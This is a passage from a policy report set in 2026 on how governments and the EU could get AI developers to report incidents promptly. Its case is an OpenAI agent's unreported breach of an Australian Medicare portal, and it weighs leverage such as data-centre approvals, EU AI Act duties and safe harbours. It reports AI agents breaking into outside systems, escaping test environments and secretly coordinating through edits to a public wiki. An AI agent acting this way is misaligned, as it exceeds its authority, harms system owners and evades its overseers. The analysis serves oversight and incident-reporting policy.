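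OpenAI could also use publicity to its advantage. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Bad publicity encourages companies to report early only if reporting early reduces it. Albanese could hardly have promised to stay silent about a break-in at Medicare, but he could have said publicly that OpenAI reported it promptly, if it had.

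Parliament had set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" as it learned of the breach, and that elected representatives should make more of these decisions. David Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that his company's long investigation of its own agents had found no breaches of Australian government systems. The Straits Times carried both statements in a Reuters report, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

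Kwon and Anthropic's regional policy head, David Masters, both told the committee that they would accept a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their decision. This was the clearest concession of the affair, but Australian pressure may have had little to do with it. A reporting law would also bind a company's competitors, and it would spare the company from having to invent a standard during an incident, which is the difficulty Kwon described.

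Legislation was also a prospect before the breach became public. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, had promised national standards for AI. The breach strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027 and gave both companies a reason to appear cooperative while officials were still drafting.

### Data centres as leverage

Data centre approvals were probably worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than anything else Australia could offer. Developers were planning large facilities in Australia, and each company had agreed to be the main buyer of the computing power. The Straits Times reported that in October both companies were still waiting for the projects to be cleared. This gave them a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the Australian government, whatever their own government did.

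None of the accounts shows Australia threatening to delay an approval over the Medicare breach. The committee came closest to connecting approvals with the breach. In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, it recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Early access would amount to a capability warning, which an incident-reporting law would not normally provide.

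As a conditional offer, data-centre approval does well on two of the four tests. The companies want it, and they know about it long before an incident, so it can influence a decision they have to make overnight. But Australia might not be able to keep withholding it, because a government has most power over a data centre before it is built. Once the site is running, only a licence that officials can suspend or decline to renew would preserve that leverage.

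The committee's final report proposes licences for large data centres. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes standards for power, water and location, and says the report does not specify who would need a licence or who would issue it. Australia would have to add a condition if it wanted licence holders to report incidents promptly.

Australia also seems unlikely to carry out the threat. The committee hopes that data centres will bring local jobs, training and computing capacity for Australian researchers, and a refusal would put these at risk. The refusal would first hurt the data centre's developer, who had nothing to do with the breach. In November, Marles said AI "is not a technology we can run away from". A company that heard this might reasonably conclude that officials would complain about a late report but still grant a building permit.

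A condition on training in Australia also does not cover models that a company trains elsewhere. The committee suggests that laboratories could meet the same requirements for those models through the network of national AI safety institutes, but that depends on other governments cooperating. The approvals give OpenAI a reason to write to the Australian government, but they matter far less to the US government than to the companies, so they give American officials little reason to write.

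Australia had two other possible levers, copyright exemptions and a criminal investigation, but they played a smaller part. Both companies wanted exemptions from copyright law for training their models, and the government refused, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Nobody appears to have tied that dispute to incident reporting. Albanese said in September that investigators would consider whether to refer the breach to the police, but the Australian Federal Police later told the committee that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That answer does not establish that the agent broke no current law, although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that it broke none. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles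 said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law.

### "Mandatory" or "consider"?

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Many news reports treated this as a decision to impose a reporting duty. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, Australia "will make it mandatory" for AI companies to report at once when their models go rogue. Albanese encouraged this reading by telling reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting.

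The recommendation itself says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI incidents. Accepting it therefore commits the government to considering a reporting duty, but not to creating one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

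The press reports had some basis, however, because Albanese promised more than the review had recommended. He said that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties", and that a bill due in parliament in 2027 would include mandatory safety and security protections. National AI standards, which he expected by the end of 2026, would set out how companies should notify the government. "Mandatory" therefore describes the government's stated intention. In early December OpenAI still had no new legal duty to report the next incident, and it was unclear how long any future deadline would be.

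The government said it would consider six obligations for AI companies:

- maintaining security controls throughout development and use;
- identifying and managing serious risks from their models;
- notifying the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
- allowing independent evaluation of their models;
- publishing their safety and security frameworks;
- responding to updated standards as the technology changes.

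Two of the recommendations could work against each other. One is that officials explore legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly. The other is that they consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The offence would make it riskier for developers to file the reports that the protection is meant to encourage, unless the protection also covered the offence. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wanted criminal liability for the people in charge because, he said, the companies are too wealthy for fines to hurt them. If he is right, a regulator that could only impose fines would not scare companies into reporting incidents, but companies would also have less reason to hide them.

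The parliamentary committee finished its final report before the 30 November deadline. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* described it on 24 November. The report's 46 recommendations, which do not change the law, include clear deadlines for incident reports and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems.

Australia obtained an apology, public testimony and two companies' support for a reporting law, and it may eventually get the law itself. These all came after OpenAI's email, so they cannot explain why OpenAI sent it. Services Australia had apparently not detected the break-in, so it may have seemed unlikely that anyone would discover it and trace it to OpenAI. A company that weighed only the threat of exposure might have said nothing. OpenAI did report the break-in, though late and to the wrong place, and Australia is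 not known to have offered anything in return. OpenAI's review of past runs had produced a list of incidents, and it was disclosing others in the same month. Australia's pressure may still affect how developers handle the next incident, because they have now seen what can follow a late notice, but no later case has yet tested whether they will report sooner.

### How a slow recipient devalues a warning

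Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified his government "unacceptable", and ministers said the disclosure was inadequate. OpenAI could have telephoned a senior official. Instead it reported the break-in in an email that looked like an ordinary report of a software flaw, so the staff who opened it had some excuse for treating it as routine. But Services Australia had set up the inbox to receive security reports. The review's terms of reference also included the "pathways" for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that officials thought the existing ones were not clear enough.

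A 2024 audit called Services Australia's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents "partly effective" and found that the agency was not well placed to keep services running or recover them after a major breach, Information Age reported. The agency agreed to all 10 recommendations addressed to it, according to ANAO, the national audit office. The audit does not prove that the same faults delayed the email in 2026. The government has not published the findings of its rapid review, which might have explained the nine days.

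The delay did little harm because the agent had finished months earlier and the portal held no personal records. A warning about an attack in progress would have been much less useful after nine days. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Confirming the Medicare flaw took about five days. By Burke's estimate, an attacker who found it on the day OpenAI wrote could have exploited it before anyone in Canberra opened the email.

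Slow handling also makes sending a warning less worthwhile. The sender takes on most of the harm from disclosure as soon as it sends the message, because a foreign government then has its admission on file. Any help in return, such as logs from the affected network or a joint effort to stop the agent, comes only once the recipient acts. In the condition for warning, A + p(B + L) > C, a slow recipient reduces A, the value of that help. With invented values of 0.3 for p, 8 for B, 4 for L and 5 for C, a state warns when A is 2, because the total is 5.6. If it expects slow handling to halve the help, A falls to 1 and the state doesn't warn, because the total is only 4.6.

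Reading warnings promptly is also one of the few improvements a non-frontier state can make without anyone else's consent. Australia could give developers and foreign governments a contact point staffed at all hours by people who have the authority to wake senior officials and know enough to tell a break-in from a routine bug report. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre. Its analysts were examining the flaw overnight by 14 September, four days after the email arrived.

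## Would market access or legal recognition bring warnings?

A state with a large market can make incident reporting a condition of selling there. An AI developer that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever its laboratories are, so the EU can require it to report incidents without needing the agreement of the US or Chinese government. This puts pressure on the developer's government only indirectly, if its companies complain to it about lost sales. Market access is therefore better at producing failure warnings, which a company can give itself, than attack warnings, many of which start with intelligence agencies that don't depend on European customers.

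The EU could use its market more gently by offering a frontier AI state regulatory recognition in return for warnings. The EU would accept that state's rules or checks as good enough to satisfy its own, so companies wouldn't have to go through both. It has tried something similar with personal data, and the United States changed its rules for electronic spying to keep the benefit.

### What EU law makes developers report

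As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes this duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk.

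The EU AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads files it should not have seen may cause none of these.

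A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
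| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and the root cause.

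If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and the breach had counted as serious, Services Australia would have heard about it at least 24 days sooner. Even five days is a long time if the intruder is still inside the network.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

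A fine deters concealment only if someone is likely to discover the incident. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a developer, which should make discovery more likely. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives developers slightly less reason to conceal incidents, though the statement includes no promise of a lighter penalty.

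### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

The European Commission learned of the summer's two best-known incidents much sooner than the Australian government learned of the Medicare incident. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before making their incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack only days before admitting it, so it must have told the Commission within about five days of the discovery.

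The legal duty probably helped, but the comparison with Australia doesn't isolate its effect. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI was about to admit its part publicly, so OpenAI gave up very little secrecy by telling the Commission first. The Commission's power to fine had also not yet taken effect.

Two less prominent incidents are more revealing because independent researchers exposed both. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. In some cases they also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Other researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages,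 in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not notified the Commission of the DseWiki episode. This seems to conflict with ABC Color's account, in which the Commission, answering questions about the wiki, confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI. In that statement, the Commission did not say which incident the report covered or when it arrived. The report may have been the one on Hugging Face.

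Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible, because the wiki edits caused no deaths or power station shutdowns. But OpenAI agents had been cooperating without permission on DseWiki for weeks before other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI knew about the cooperation by June, a report then would have helped defenders more than the one that followed the attack.

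### Enforcement after the summer

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

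In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. "Investigating" may overstate how far the matter had gone, because on 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still described opening an investigation as something the Commission could do later. She told Portuguese journalists that first actions are always requests for information.

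Virkkunen also disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had corrected, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said that incident reports were arriving but did not give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission had not announced a fine by then.

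One explanation she gave, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), is that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. No penalty for late reporting can fix that, so the rest of the European rules may matter more here than the reporting duty. They require developers to monitor their models, and the Code adds that signatories must follow media reports and research and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. The owner of a wiki full of strange edits would then know where to report them. Better monitoring might also have shortened the longest part of the Medicare delay, which was the time before OpenAI noticed the breach.

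### Models that stay inside the company

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the AI Act may not cover tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Because of this exemption, specialists doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and this affects the EU market.

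Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. A future incident could differ by involving only an unreleased model. It would then be harder to bring under the Act than the July attack, which also involved a released model.

The duty to report incidents is even less likely to cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a developer has not put a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could use its most powerful system for months to write code or design experiments without having to report incidents to the European Commission. If an AI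 agent then left the company's network and damaged a European hospital, the Commission could argue that the exemption had ended, but it would receive the first notice after the harm.

Article 52 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a capability warning. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission then knows that a very large model is coming, but not whether it can break into hospital computer systems. A developer with no plans to sell in Europe could also argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission at all.

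### Passing reports to other states

Article 55 does not say that an incident must happen in Europe to be reportable. On a broad reading, it could have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to the EU while Australia, the victim, was still planning its first reporting law. The EU might then learn about harm in other countries before their governments do.

Article 78 of the Act makes information from developers confidential, but it lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that adequately protects it. The confidentiality rules do not affect the rights and duties of the Commission and member states to circulate warnings. Public accounts of the summer's reports do not describe the Commission passing any of them to a government outside the EU.

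Australia, Japan or a small country with no leverage over OpenAI could get warnings while giving up little by making a confidentiality arrangement with the European Commission. They could offer reports from their own regulators in return. But every new recipient makes leaks more likely, and a developer that expects its report to reach 20 governments will write it more cautiously. The Commission could reduce both risks by passing on only what a defender needs and keeping the analysis of the model to itself.

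### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia have much smaller AI markets than the EU, but in January 2026 they showed how quickly a state can cut off access to its market. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had written to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand effective technical and moderation safeguards against Grok's sexualised images of real people. It said the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X to explain itself, and Malaysia blocked Grok the next day.

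X had limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X set out its new measures in a letter. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the violations returned.

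Four days is very fast, but the two governments weren't the only ones putting pressure on the company. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and Just Security also lists action by France, India, Brazil, the European Commission and California's attorney general. Nobody outside the company can say which of these actions made it respond. The country-by-country response also shows the limit of a national ban. Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

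Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia asked for notice of future incidents. Such a demand would have been harder to enforce, because anyone with a Grok account could check whether it still produced the images, but a regulator can't check in the same way whether a company has kept quiet about an agent that escaped last month. Closing a market works best on faults that the regulator can see for itself, and warnings are meant to reveal the faults it can't see.

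### How European privacy law changed American surveillance

The EU's rules on personal data provide the strongest evidence that market access can change how a superpower's intelligence agencies behave. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a foreign country only if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. Without this "adequacy decision", a company needs special contracts or other safeguards for each transfer, and regulators can stop the transfers if the safeguards are too weak.

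The Commission approved a first arrangement for the United States in 2000. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance, and Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook could not protect his data from it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in October 2015. The Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement in 2016, and the court struck down the replacement in July 2020. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court.

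American companies then faced losses. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States and ordered it to stop. The White House valued the economic relationship that depends on these transfers at $7.1 trillion. The companies had good reason to want the dispute settled. Only Washington could settle it, because the court objected to the conduct of American intelligence agencies.

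Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, limits signals intelligence (the interception of communications) to a list of legitimate objectives. It requires agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate to a recognised intelligence priority. It also lets foreigners complain to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who reviews the case first. A new Data Protection Review Court can then issue a binding decision, though the person complaining never learns whether an agency was watching them.

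Under the order, each side's concession depends on the other's. The US Attorney General may extend the right to complain only to countries that allow, or are expected to allow, commercial transfers of personal data to the United States, and can withdraw it later. The Attorney General named the EU as eligible on 30 June 2023, but the designation took effect only when the Commission adopted its new adequacy decision on 10 July.

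That decision has held up better in court than its predecessors. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. But the General Court assessed the arrangement as it stood in 2023, and the safeguards it relied on have since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that reviews how agencies apply the order, which left the board without a quorum. A president could also revoke the order.

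Much of the EU's bargaining power came from judges whom the Commission did not control. The Commission twice accepted terms that the court later found too weak, and it might have kept doing so. The threat to stop data transfers was credible because American negotiators could not persuade a court to overlook the problem for the sake of good relations. An AI arrangement that officials can waive would be much easier to bargain away.

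The precedent is a limited guide to warnings. Seven years passed between the first judgment and the executive order, and the order changed published rules for secret activity, so outsiders cannot measure how much less the agencies collect. Admitting a recent accident is also harder for a government than restraining future surveillance, and the order doesn't require the United States to tell Europe about anything that has gone wrong.

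### What a recognition deal could contain

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2024 IDAIS declaration by scientists from China and Western countries, suggested making market access depend on meeting global standards, and asked states to work towards mutual recognition of their safety frameworks. Just Security's proposal for a network of safety institutes also includes mutual recognition of safety assessments. Neither offers recognition in exchange for copies of incident notices, but an agreement could combine the two.

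A deal could start with the external tests that Virkkunen described, because developers must have outside experts examine very capable models. The Commission could accept an examination by the US testing centre, CAISI, as meeting this requirement. American developers would avoid a second round of tests, and their most sensitive results could stay in the United States. In return, the US government would send the AI Office a copy of any incident notice about a model on sale in Europe within a day or two of receiving it. If it withheld one, the Commission would suspend its recognition of CAISI's examinations, and European experts would have to test the next model.

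This offer meets the timing condition, since officials would know the terms long before an incident. It also meets the condition that Europe can withhold the benefit, because the Commission decides whether to grant recognition. Its value is less certain, because a second set of tests takes a frontier developer some money and a few weeks, a small burden compared with the disruption that a halt to data transfers threatened.

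Recognizing foreign incident reports would be a worse deal for Europe than recognizing foreign tests. If the Commission let a developer report only to Washington and relied on Washington to forward the report, an American official could delay or edit a notice that the EU already receives directly. Without a specific federal duty to report AI incidents, Washington might have nothing to forward. China's 2023 rules do require AI providers to report to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute notes that these rules concern unlawful content and misuse, with no direct link to catastrophic risks.

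The EU would do better to keep the company's duty and also ask for the government's copy, because the company and the government would each find it harder to withhold the notice if the other might send it. The condition for warning is A + p(B + L) > C. As in earlier examples, C is 5 and L is 4, and A is zero because the deal offers no immediate help. If the chance of discovery, p, is 0.3, recognition (B) has to be worth more than 12.7 before the US government would pass on the notice. If officials expect the company to tell Brussels anyway, p might be 0.7, and B would only have to be worth more than about 3.1.

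A government's copy of a report could be useful even if the company has already reported, because the government may know which other companies the same agent attacked, or whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen the model. Legal recognition could give the government a reason to add this information, though the agencies that hold it would still decide how much to release.

### Would Europe keep its threat?

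In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with substantial extra tariffs and limits on advanced chip exports. When the European Commission fined X €120 million that December under its rules for online platforms, the US trade representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. A fine on OpenAI for a late incident report could bring the same response, so the Commission would have to decide that the fine was worth risking a trade dispute.

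The evidence since then is mixed. The Commission fined X after the August threat. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The same amendment left the reporting duty for the most capable models in force, and the power to fine their developers took effect on schedule a week later.

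Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that the EU will not be able to use these powers when it matters. He thinks rules that reach foreign developers through a consumer market work best when they attract little attention. Officials add them at a technical level, companies build compliance teams around them, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. He thinks Europe's privacy law succeeded this way. But presidents now pay attention to AI, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can enlist the US administration against it.

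The summer of 2026 only partly supports Leicht's prediction. AI was front-page news everywhere, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still told the European Commission about their best-known incidents, and Virkkunen said the companies had answered her first requests. Reporting may be too small a burden for them to ask the White House for help. Both companies had told an Australian committee that they would accept a reporting law, which suggests they don't consider one a serious burden. But Leicht's prediction is about enforcement that hurts companies, such as a large fine or an order to withdraw a model, and the Commission has not yet tried any.

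Leicht concedes that the European rules may have created useful channels for transparency, though he is unsure how much they add to California's SB 53. They do add something for governments outside the United States, because a report under Article 55 goes to Brussels, while a report under SB 53 goes to Californian officials, who have no duty to send it to Europe.

A harder problem is that Europe wants access to American models. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers cannot build frontier AI and will need to import it, partly because attackers will have near-frontier systems and a defender with a weaker one is at a disadvantage. If the Commission banned an American model over a late report, it could deprive European companies of the tool they use to find the flaws an escaped agent exploits. OpenAI would know this, so a threat to close the market would be hard to believe unless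 the model was very dangerous. A threat to fine the company is easier to believe because the model would stay available.

Developers can also withdraw from a market on their own initiative. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and Meta withheld a new model there, both citing European regulation. Those disputes concerned competition and privacy rules that affect how a product works, and a duty to report accidents is a weaker reason to give up so many customers. A developer is more likely to withhold a single model than to leave entirely. It might sell its ordinary models in Europe but not its most powerful one, and Europe would then lose its claim to warnings about the system most likely to cause a serious incident.

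Market access gives the EU less leverage over Chinese developers, many of which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The AI Act's reporting duty covers such models if they pose systemic risk, but a laboratory with few sales or assets in Europe has little to lose by ignoring it. Alibaba has more to lose because it does a lot of business in Europe. If one of the smaller laboratories had an incident, the EU would probably depend on a warning from the Chinese government, which the Act does not bind.

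## Would a promise not to punish bring warnings?

A government that wants warnings can promise to treat whoever sends one leniently. This reduces the harm to the sender from disclosure but doesn't increase the benefit. One such promise is a safe harbour, under which whoever reports in time faces reduced penalties, or none, for what they report. Other promises cover trade, blame and secrecy.

| Promise | Loss it reduces | Who could break it |
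|---|---|---|
| No blanket ban on the developer's products | Lost sales | Ministers and regulators |
| No public blame before an inquiry | Damage to the reputation of the company and its government | Ministers and opposition politicians |
| Limited liability for what the report contains | Fines and lawsuits | Regulators, prosecutors, courts |
| Confidentiality for an agreed period | Leaked secrets and unpatched flaws | Officials, parliaments, journalists |

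A small country that buys little AI offers a developer almost nothing by promising not to ban the developer's products, because a ban would do little harm. But any country that receives a warning could leak it, so even the smallest country has something to offer by promising to keep the warning secret.

A promise not to fine or ban a developer mainly helps the company, so it is more likely to bring warnings from companies than from the US or Chinese government, unless it comes with confidentiality that both governments trust.

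We can use the condition for warning, A + p(B + L) > C, to work out how much a sender must trust a promise before it will warn. With the earlier invented values of 2 for A, 8 for B, 4 for L, 0.3 for p and 10 for C, the left side is 5.6, which is less than C, so the sender stays silent. Suppose the promises would reduce C by 6 if the recipient kept them, and the sender thinks the chance of that is q. The expected value of C is then 10 − 6q, which is below 5.6 only when q is above about 0.73, so a sender who thinks the chance is two in three still stays silent.

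### The bargain in disease reporting

Since the nineteenth century, governments have given each other early warnings in exchange for restraint in how they respond. The first international sanitary conference met in 1851 to deal with cholera without closing trade routes. According to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, the conference began what David Fidler calls the "classical regime" of international health, in which states notify each other of disease and limit health measures that harm trade.

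The International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), combine a duty to warn with limits on how other states may respond. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Under Article 43, other states may take stricter measures than the WHO advises, but these must rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than the reasonable alternatives would. A state that significantly interferes with traffic, for example by refusing entry for more than 24 hours, must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot penalise it.

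The SARS epidemic shows why early notice matters. China reported 300 cases to the WHO on 11 February 2003. It later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report. The disease reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

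South Africa, by contrast, reported a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced the finding the next day. Britain announced that evening that it would halt flights from six southern African countries. The EU's members and the United States imposed restrictions within days, although the WHO advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it.

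The bans did not stop South African scientists from reporting two more Omicron subvariants the following April. Many of them worked in universities and routinely published quickly. A government that controls its laboratories more tightly might have responded to the bans by not reporting later variants.

### Do trade and travel barriers delay reports?

In *Provoking Barriers*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop (2017) argues that states have a reason to hide outbreaks because other governments cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive measures after an outbreak is reported. In both the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO advice, which supports her argument. Worsnop adds that the WHO may make this worse by declaring an international emergency, because the declaration does not increase the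 consequences of ignoring its advice.

These figures show that governments break the bargain, but not that breaking it delays reports. Worsnop also examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness, not just inability, caused delays. This is the most direct evidence available, but it omits any outbreak that a government successfully hid. Governments also rarely admit that they chose to wait, so researchers have to infer unwillingness from a country's circumstances.

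Other research points to different causes. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared official WHO reports with ProMED-mail, an informal network that circulates news of outbreaks. It linked adoption of the 2005 health regulations to a smaller gap, which suggests that a bargain with no penalties may still help. But the study used data on national development from a single year, and a sharp drop in the gap in 2003 may have distorted its results. It also linked civil liberties to faster reporting, and the study that describes the SARS delay linked the internet and a free press to faster reporting. Governments may report sooner where they expect the news to come out anyway. That expectation corresponds to a higher p in the condition for warning, and a promise of restraint does not raise p.

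Punishment can also discourage countries from looking for outbreaks. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) call the trade and travel restrictions that follow a report "reporting sanctions", and argue that they weaken the incentive to search as well as to report. This matters for AI because OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by choosing to search billions of old test runs, and a developer that expects a fine for each discovery has a reason to search fewer.

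The health bargain is more generous than a bargain over AI should be, for two reasons. First, a developer has a weaker claim to forgiveness than South Africa had, because it builds and runs the agent that breaks into a hospital's systems, whereas South Africa did not create Omicron. Second, suspending a faulty model may stop the damage at once, while a travel ban often comes too late to keep a virus out. A government could reasonably promise not to ban all of a developer's products, but it should never promise to let the dangerous one keep running.

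### Writing a safe harbour for AI incidents

The promise would first need to define what counts as reporting in time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports or impossible burdens. Splitting the report into two notices would avoid this. A developer might have 48 hours to send the first, starting when it has good reason to believe that its system entered or harmed someone else's system. That notice would give only the dates, network addresses, accounts and files touched, and the second could explain the incident weeks later.

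Under such a rule, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case nearly four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The company could have sent a short first notice before it finished validating the facts.

If the reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. The safe harbour should therefore protect only developers that keep records of their agents' activity and search them at set intervals. If a proper search would have found an incident in June, a developer that finds it in August should not be able to treat it as newly discovered.

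The excluded conduct could be a short list:

- ordering the intrusion, or knowingly allowing it;
- destroying or falsifying records;
- leaving the system running after learning what it had done;
- repeating a failure that the developer had already undertaken to fix.

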